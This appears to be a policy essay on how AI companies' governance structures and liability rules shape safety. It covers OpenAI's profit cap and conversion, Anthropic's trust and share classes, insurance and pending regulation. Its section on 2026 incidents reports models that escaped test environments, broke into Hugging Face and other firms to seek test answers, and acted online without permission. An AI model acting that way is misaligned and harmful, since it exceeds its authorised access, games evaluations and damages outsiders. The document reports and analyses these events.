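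People who expect competition to erode safety think unusual company structures will fail, as the pledges did. Those who trust public rules expect the structures to hold only where someone outside the company can enforce them. If owners can profit from safety, it is unclear why a company would need a special structure to protect its mission from them.

### How well-meaning shareholders cause drift

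The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a company can drift towards amoral conduct even when its shareholders care about ethics. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains their theory and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose shares in a clean company are worth $100 each, and a buyer who plans to run it in a dirtier but more profitable way offers $105. One shareholder would give up $20 a share to prevent the damage, but her shares have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. Refusing costs her about $5 a share, while the damage she can expect to prevent is worth only

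$20 × 0.001 = $0.02

a share to her. She sells, and so do the others, although they would all have preferred to turn the buyer away. Directors who want to keep their jobs see this coming and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves.

Hart and Zingales suggested several defences, including shares with unequal voting rights and an entrenched board like a charity's. Each takes power from ordinary shareholders, and between them OpenAI and Anthropic have tried both.

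Becoming a public benefit corporation protects directors who want to be careful, but it does little to compel the others. Even the protection adds less than one might expect. As Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly call it good for shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so the people whom the company might harm have no such right.

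### OpenAI's cap on profits

From 2019, OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled for-profit subsidiaries, which raised money from investors and paid staff partly in shares. The non-profit's directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", and it kept the rights to any artificial general intelligence for the non-profit.

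OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. This limit was very high, but it might eventually have taken effect if the company had kept it. Applied to the whole $13 billion that Microsoft invested, it would have allowed Microsoft $1.3 trillion. A return that large seemed fanciful in 2019, but Anthropic's stock market value reached roughly $1.75 trillion in November 2026.

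Weiss doubts that even a lower cap would have restrained investors, because the largest ones can profit in other ways. For instance, if OpenAI spent $20 billion a year on an investor's cloud computing, at a 25 per cent profit margin, the investor would earn $5 billion a year outside the cap. Large technology companies also invest to get early access to new models.

A cap can even make investors less patient. Suppose a company could launch a product now and be worth 100 for certain, or spend two years making it safer and be worth either 60 or 200, with equal chances. Waiting is worth more on average (130), but investors whose gains stop at 120 would value it at only

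(60 + 120) ÷ 2 = 90

and would rather launch now. The same arithmetic discourages reckless gambles, though, so a cap could help or harm the public depending on which gambles investors give up.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to take them. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left.

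People still disagree about the reason for the dismissal. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

The board lost because it could not run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, even though nobody had outvoted the board or taken it to court. Both the staff and Microsoft had a stake in the profits, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders". Investors had been arranging to buy shares from employees, but after Altman's dismissal they began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at nothing. A sale that went through in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its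 valuation a year earlier. Microsoft had even more leverage than the staff, because Altman had said that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

On this account, OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, who were not much of a threat, while giving a financial interest to the groups that could shut the company down. Young AI companies can hardly avoid giving such groups a stake, because they need scarce researchers and vast computing power, and for years they had little except shares to pay with.

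The chapter presents its account of motives as speculation. Staff may have acted out of loyalty, or because the board had told them so little. Employees with shares do not always push a company towards profit. Google's staff had money at stake when they protested against military work in 2018. The events of 2023 are strong evidence that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could defeat the board, but weaker evidence that they did so for money.

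### OpenAI's conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold a "significant" stake. Critics expected the non-profit to lose control. In April 2025, AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Usually, only the state attorney general and a charity's own directors can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

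OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025 on different terms. Investors now hold ordinary shares without a cap, but the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. Some of its powers come from an agreement with California's attorney general:

- **Directors.** The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- **Releases.** The foundation's safety committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
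- **Duties.** Directors must ignore investors' interests when they decide questions of safety and security.
- **Major transactions.** The foundation can veto them.

The foundation's power to halt a release may prove more useful than the old OpenAI board's power to dismiss Altman, because it lets the foundation object to one decision without threatening the whole company. The old board could only try persuasion or set off a crisis by dismissing him. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also had intermediate options, which let it gradually increase the pressure on a badly run plant.

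But the foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. Fried and Reiter observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the foundation put all but one of them on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Studies of foundation-owned companies, which are common in parts of Europe, suggest that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps restrain the profit motive.

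The foundation also owns 26 per cent of the company, so it gains $26 billion whenever OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law, considers the final terms stronger than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The temptation may be worse because the money would go to charity, so directors can feel virtuous about choosing growth. Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes.

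Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, sued in 2024 to defend its original structure. He accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the conversion while the case continued. OpenAI converted that October, and the new structure was still in place in November 2026. Delaware law gives donors no right to enforce a charity's duties, which is one reason the attorneys general had much more influence on the terms than Musk did.

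OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from its stated mission. In its tax return for 2023, it described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in the return for 2024 it mentioned only ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The new wording matches OpenAI's older charter, and the purpose in its 2015 certificate of incorporation did not mention safety either, which makes the change weaker evidence of drift. The summary on a tax form is also not legally binding. The committee's right to halt a release protects the public more than the word "safely" did, provided that the committee is willing to use it.

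### Anthropic's trust

As a safeguard, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The trust has not always been able to use its majority. In early October 2026 it was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four seats had been empty since May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He could therefore have won a vote with the support of the two other directors the trust had not chosen, even if all three of the trust's directors opposed him. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

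Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when the post appeared, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trustees were. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company, and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake, can sue to enforce the agreement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this as odd, because shareholders might sue trustees who lost them money but would have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something dangerous and profitable.

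### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The base offering raised about $81 billion, a record, according to the Associated Press. To prepare for the listing, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The table sets out the new arrangement, based on Anthropic and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

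| Holder | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose | Lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days |
| The trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No say in general shareholder votes |
| Employees, through Class E shares | Vote on a few specified matters | No claim on profits from these shares |
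| Holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy | Divide the other 49.9% of general votes | The founders can outvote them |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N shares | The same claim on profits as Class A | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Anthropic warned buyers that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can still sue over the company's public purpose if they own enough shares. In Delaware, $2 million worth is enough, which was about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

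The founders can keep control while owning very little of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so together they own about 10 per cent. If they all keep a pledge to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, they will own about 2 per cent and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. If a majority of them cannot agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

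This should prevent the drift that Hart and Zingales described, because no buyer can take over Anthropic by tempting scattered shareholders. But it relies on the founders' judgement, and founders with voting control can neglect the public too. Zuckerberg has long had such control of Meta, which began hiding like counts from teenagers by default only after the states sued.

The trust is a limited check on the founders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under Anthropic's filing, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so the trust would have to act mainly through the directors it chooses. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that the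 board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting Anthropic's founders overrule the trust if employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. They may be good at noticing when managers mislead them, but they would depend on the company's staff or outside evaluators to explain what a model can do.

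The trust should become more powerful with time, because it has no expiry date and will be the strongest body in the company once enough founders leave. By contrast, after WhatsApp's founders left, nobody with power there shared their opposition to advertising.

Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without holding any votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Interest on the chip notes is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so if Anthropic owed the full $42 billion, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in the first year. A director who wanted to delay a model would have to consider both the revenue targets and the growing debt, which supports the claim that suppliers, as well as shareholders, can pull a company away from its mission.

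### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that guardians will do too little, because guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission and spend their time with founders, investors and staff who want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter accept this but think people have neglected the opposite danger, that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

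The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who would choose their own successors, overrule it on Ben & Jerry's "social mission". For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling in Israel was inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever.

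In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the company in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board nearly wiped out the value of investors' stakes, and several of the researchers thought to care most about safety eventually left to found competitors. OpenAI may have ended up less safe than if the board had done nothing.

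Fried and Reiter conclude that companies should let investors dismiss the guardians of a company's mission. Before Anthropic's share offering, a large enough majority of its shareholders could dissolve the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to make the trustees more cautious. They think OpenAI's 2025 conversion did little to reduce the danger, because investors there still cannot dismiss the foundation's directors.

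Two failures are a small sample, and neither is clear-cut. Unilever's investors were also angry about its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the quarrel over ice cream probably explains only part of the company's losses. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's board acted for the sake of safety at all. Fried and Reiter also count harm to investors as a failure, but a guardian that never costs investors money is doing little to protect the mission. They argue more convincingly that a guardian can defeat its own purpose by acting without enough support.

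Weiss reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Outside directors may have better motives than a company's managers, but they know less about its technology, and danger can come from a mistake as easily as from greed. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse. OpenAI's board faced that choice in 2023. Reinstating Altman may have been the best option left for the mission, although it ended the board's independence.

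A "kill switch" makes such a crisis less likely by making the mission's guardians afraid to act, which is why people who worry about mission drift object to it. The share offering has also changed who can threaten the guardians. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, founders and employees can now overrule Anthropic's trust by a formal vote. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get the same result.

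Weiss also fears that unusual structures will scare away the money and talent that responsible companies need. Anthropic's offering is evidence against this, because buyers paid a record sum for shares with almost no influence. Accepting so little influence was not unusual, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But investors badly wanted to own Anthropic, and a less successful start-up might not get the same terms.

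### Three companies with similar missions

If structure matters, companies with different structures should behave differently. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares three companies that say they want to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation; OpenAI has been a non-profit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation; and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. Lévesque concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of their financial interests, because they depend on investors to pay the rising cost of training and running AI.

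Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened an important promise between 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic did no better than Google despite their unusual structures. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is an exception, since it put a great deal of revenue at risk. But Amodei announced that decision as chief executive, and nothing public suggests that the company's trust forced him to make it. Even if Anthropic had behaved better throughout, it would be hard to tell whether the trust was the reason, because founders who care about safety are more likely both to set up a trust and to run a careful company.

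The three companies differ more in who could make them keep to their missions. Google's stated mission has no special legal force. Anthropic's could be enforced by its trust and by shareholders who own enough stock to sue. OpenAI has changed its structure more than the others, yet it now has the strongest outside enforcers, because its foundation is a charity and two states' attorneys general reviewed the terms on which the foundation kept control.

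### What the structures have prevented

The clearest success so far is that OpenAI's non-profit still controls the company. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a conversion that critics expected to end that control, but they settled for one that preserved it. The non-profit form mattered because it gave public officials a right to object. Those officials did let OpenAI remove the cap on profits. The outcome supports the view that public rules decide which protections survive, although the rules in this case were old charity laws not written with AI in mind.

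There is no public record of Anthropic's trust overruling the company's managers. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. They may also have had influence that the public can't see, since managers may never propose a plan they expect directors to oppose. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model also doesn't show whether the trust can restrain managers, because Amodei wanted the delay.

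These structures would face a real test if the guardians refused something profitable that the chief executive wanted. At OpenAI, the safety committee might halt a model that Altman considered ready while a rival was about to release a similar one. At Anthropic, the trust's directors might vote against a release that the founders supported. The refusal would have to survive the reaction of staff, suppliers and investors, as the decision to dismiss Altman did not. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share offering to put more pressure on Anthropic's structure. If a refusal lowered the share price, everyone would now see the loss within minutes. But neither company has to publish how its directors vote, so a successful refusal might never become public.

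## Whether AI companies will pay for the harm they cause, and soon enough

Owners can profit from safety only if failure is expensive for them. The accident at Three Mile Island cost the plant's owner more than ten times what it cost the public. Meta's largest bill for the harm that states say it did to teenagers came only after many of them had grown up. How soon a penalty comes matters as well as its size, because no penalty can undo irreparable harm. In 2026, several AI companies' own systems attacked outsiders, and the aftermath gives some early evidence of what such failures cost.

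### What the incidents of 2026 have cost

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with their safety guardrails switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They did not touch customer data.

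Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. CSIS judges that none of these escapes did substantial harm.

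The companies have paid very little for these harms. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI over the hack (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He asked OpenAI for a full record of what its agents had done and for $100 million of computing power to help others defend themselves. The $100 million is about 0.01 per cent of the compute target that OpenAI gave its investors the same month. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS wrote.

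A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. The group relies partly on a California law, AB 316, which stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. Without a rule like this, a developer might owe less as its systems became more independent. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because Hugging Face is not a party to the case, the group has to show that it suffered a loss itself, and it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

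By early December, governments had asked questions about the incidents but had announced no fines. Customers and investors have not visibly punished the companies either. OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported. Its annualised revenue then stayed flat at about $50 billion through October and November, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune, but competition could explain the lack of growth as easily as the incidents could. Anthropic disclosed its incidents before its share offering and still raised a record sum.

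The largest payment CSIS mentions is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case, which did not involve an accident. The settlement was less than a thousandth of the company's stock market value in November. Copyright law already gave the authors who sued a clear claim, while victims of AI agents do not yet have one as clear. Business customers are in a weak position too. OpenAI's standard contract limits what the company owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI does cover customers against copyright claims.

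### The case for compulsory insurance

Some people would apply the nuclear industry's rules to AI. Owners of nuclear plants must carry insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to make AI companies carry similar insurance.

The fullest version of this idea would make a developer's liability for catastrophes strict, exclusive and limited. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they cannot see. Under exclusive liability, they can claim only from the developer, not from its customers or suppliers, so an insurer knows whose conduct to watch. Because liability is limited, the insurer also knows the most it could have to pay. Insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one.

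Some invented figures show how this could change a decision. Suppose a developer could pay out at most $10 billion, and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. A precaution costing $150 million a year would remove the danger. It is worth

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

to society, but it saves the developer only 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, so the developer does without it. Now suppose the law sets the developer's liability at $20 billion and makes it insure the whole sum. If the insurer charges according to risk, the precaution cuts the premium by about $200 million a year, and the developer pays for it. But if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all the same, the precaution saves the developer nothing. Insurance would then have made matters worse, because the developer would no longer fear for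 its own $10 billion.

Insurance can make companies less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares this problem with insurers' efforts to prevent losses, such as inspecting customers, refusing bad risks and paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only when those efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

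Trout expects insurance to do the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care, and the least where customers already punish carelessness. A chatbot that gives bad answers loses subscribers. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer, so it had no subscription to cancel. Trout also finds several other pressures on AI companies to be careless:

- They are racing for market share.
- Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can use the results.
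- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but that company would count only its own share of the damage.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Whether an insurer can correct any of this depends on what it covers and whom it competes with. Insurers that compete for customers may set prices too low and inspect too leniently. Trout therefore recommends a single specialist insurer for a few major developers, preferably a mutual like the one that covers American reactors, with compulsory cover for catastrophes only. Trout doubts that such an insurer would emerge without a law. Under this proposal, developers could not use a pure "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which would leave no outsider with money at stake in their safety.

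A mutual insurer might be harder to run for AI than for reactors, because AI companies would be opening their laboratories to one that their closest rivals partly owned. The argument about assets is also weaker for the richest developers. A company worth more than $1 trillion could probably raise tens of billions to compensate its victims, unless the disaster also made its share price collapse. Smaller developers could not raise that much, and no one could pay for the very worst outcomes.

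### Why insurers are backing away

For now, insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and that by April state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because somebody accused it of using AI. The firm that writes standard American policy wording confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in.

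Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. In the example above, a risk-based discount on $300 million of cover would be worth $3 million a year, far too little to pay for a $150 million precaution.

Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has too short a record of them. CSIS lists costs ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. These were very different kinds of failure, so the range exaggerates the uncertainty, but an insurer still has little idea what a typical accident involving an AI agent would cost. Insurance is possible without a useful record, although the first premiums are guesswork. Nuclear reactors had no such record in 1957, and private insurers still offered $60 million of cover for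 each.

Insurers find it harder to cover losses that arrive together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, about 100 of them will claim, and an insurer with $130 million will almost always have enough. If they all rely on one AI model that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the average loss is still $100 million a year. But in most years nobody claims, and when the model fails all 10,000 do, for a total of $10 billion. Insurers cannot spread that risk by adding customers who use the same model.

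For this reason CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer neatly. The United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes. This objection is strong when a defect spreads through thousands of customers, but weaker for accidents like those of 2026, in which one developer's agents broke into a few organisations. Trout's narrow scheme would be better suited to such accidents, if they were large enough to count as catastrophes.

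Even a thriving insurance market might not make anyone safer. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied its history, concluded that insurers competed on price, asked few searching questions about security and may have encouraged extortion by reimbursing ransoms. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, are less worried about AI. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop as it did for hacking. They may be right about the market, but Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence suggests that it could develop without reducing harm.

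CSIS would start with a national database of AI incidents to collect the missing data. Companies would report minor incidents confidentially, as pilots report near misses, and the law would require them to report severe ones. Later, the government could cover losses too large for the industry. A group that included insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic has sketched how this might work. Each company would have about $500 million of private cover, followed by a shared fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS also wants governments to license independent bodies to check AI systems, an idea that came from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the CSIS report. The case for the database does not depend on this licensing, and Schwarcz and Wolff also support compulsory reporting.

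### What regulators can do now

Some measures for making AI companies pay for harm are already law, but the strongest American ones are only proposals. The table draws on CSIS, Constantin and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does, or would do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; the EU has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August | Allows fines and limits on sales |
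| US law on unfair or deceptive practices | Law; federal inquiry under way | Allows demands for documents and testimony |
| California's AB 316 | Law | Removes the defence that an AI acted on its own |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Law, signed in July | Requires outside audits, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| New York's frontier AI law | Law | Requires outside audits |
| Connecticut's licensing scheme | Law; pilot starts in July 2027 | Gives voluntary safety checks some weight in court |
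| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable to outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Bill in Congress | Sets up evaluations without binding federal safety standards |

The largest fine available is the European Commission's. Under the AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The Act's 7 per cent ceiling is for banned uses of AI.) The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it could open formal investigations in December or January. However, the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People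 familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such tests. If they are right, this fine does not apply to the stage of development at which the accidents of 2026 happened.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is 11 days' revenue. For a company with OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $1.5 billion, the same as Anthropic's copyright settlement. In the earlier example of two firms sharing a market, a fine of that size would not make the fast firm choose care, even if a regulator caught and fined every careless firm. The fast firm has revenue of 80, so its fine would be at most 2.4, while going fast brings in an extra 30. If the fine came only after an accident, it would raise the cost of an accident from 200 to 202.4, but the firm would choose care only if that cost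 passed 750.

The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also limit a model's access to the European market, which could matter more than a fine. If the fast firm made a quarter of its sales in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it 20, about eight times the largest fine.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general consumer protection power to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its shares to investors (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include a safety promise that misdescribes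 what a company is already doing. It can rarely fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The White House has already taken a more drastic step, using export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Eleven days without sales would cost a company as much as the largest European fine, so an order like this can outweigh the rewards of speed. But the government improvised the restrictions, and a company learns little about how to be careful from a penalty that follows no published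 standard. Anthropic, which is also in dispute with the Pentagon, has told investors to expect more than its share of government scrutiny. If companies think penalties depend on politics, they may spend money on lobbying instead of safety.

State laws mostly produce information. Illinois and New York require audits, but CSIS notes that neither state licenses auditors or sets standards for their independence, so a developer can choose a lenient auditor. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a company is not liable for harm if a licensed body has checked its system for that kind of risk. Supporters see this as a reward for accepting inspection. If the checks were poor, the presumption would also reduce what careless companies pay, much as the 1957 insurance law gave reactor owners less reason to fear an accident.

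### The bills in Congress

Congress has been slower than the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government, and for states to keep the right to go further.

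The three leading proposals in December would all leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require humans to keep overseeing AI research. A limit that applied to every American developer would remove much of the advantage of going fast, which no current fine can do. The draft has one Republican sponsor and is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

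None of the three would separate promotion from oversight as fully as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. Each would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. The regulator could still be more independent than the Atomic Energy Commission was, if the law made safety its only duty. But under the SAFE AI Act, the decision to block a release would belong to the commerce secretary, who is also responsible for promoting American exports. The officials who approved the Detroit reactor in 1956, despite their experts' doubts, were similarly responsible for both promoting nuclear power and overseeing its safety.

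The proposals may also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law. The cost of training the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate it would rise about 3.7-fold in those 18 months. A White House body called the SI Force has set frontier developers a much earlier deadline, 31 December, to hire outside safety auditors, but the White House can easily drop it. Almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model. For more than a year, though, the secretary might have to use them without finished safety standards and without evaluators inside the companies to identify dangerous models.
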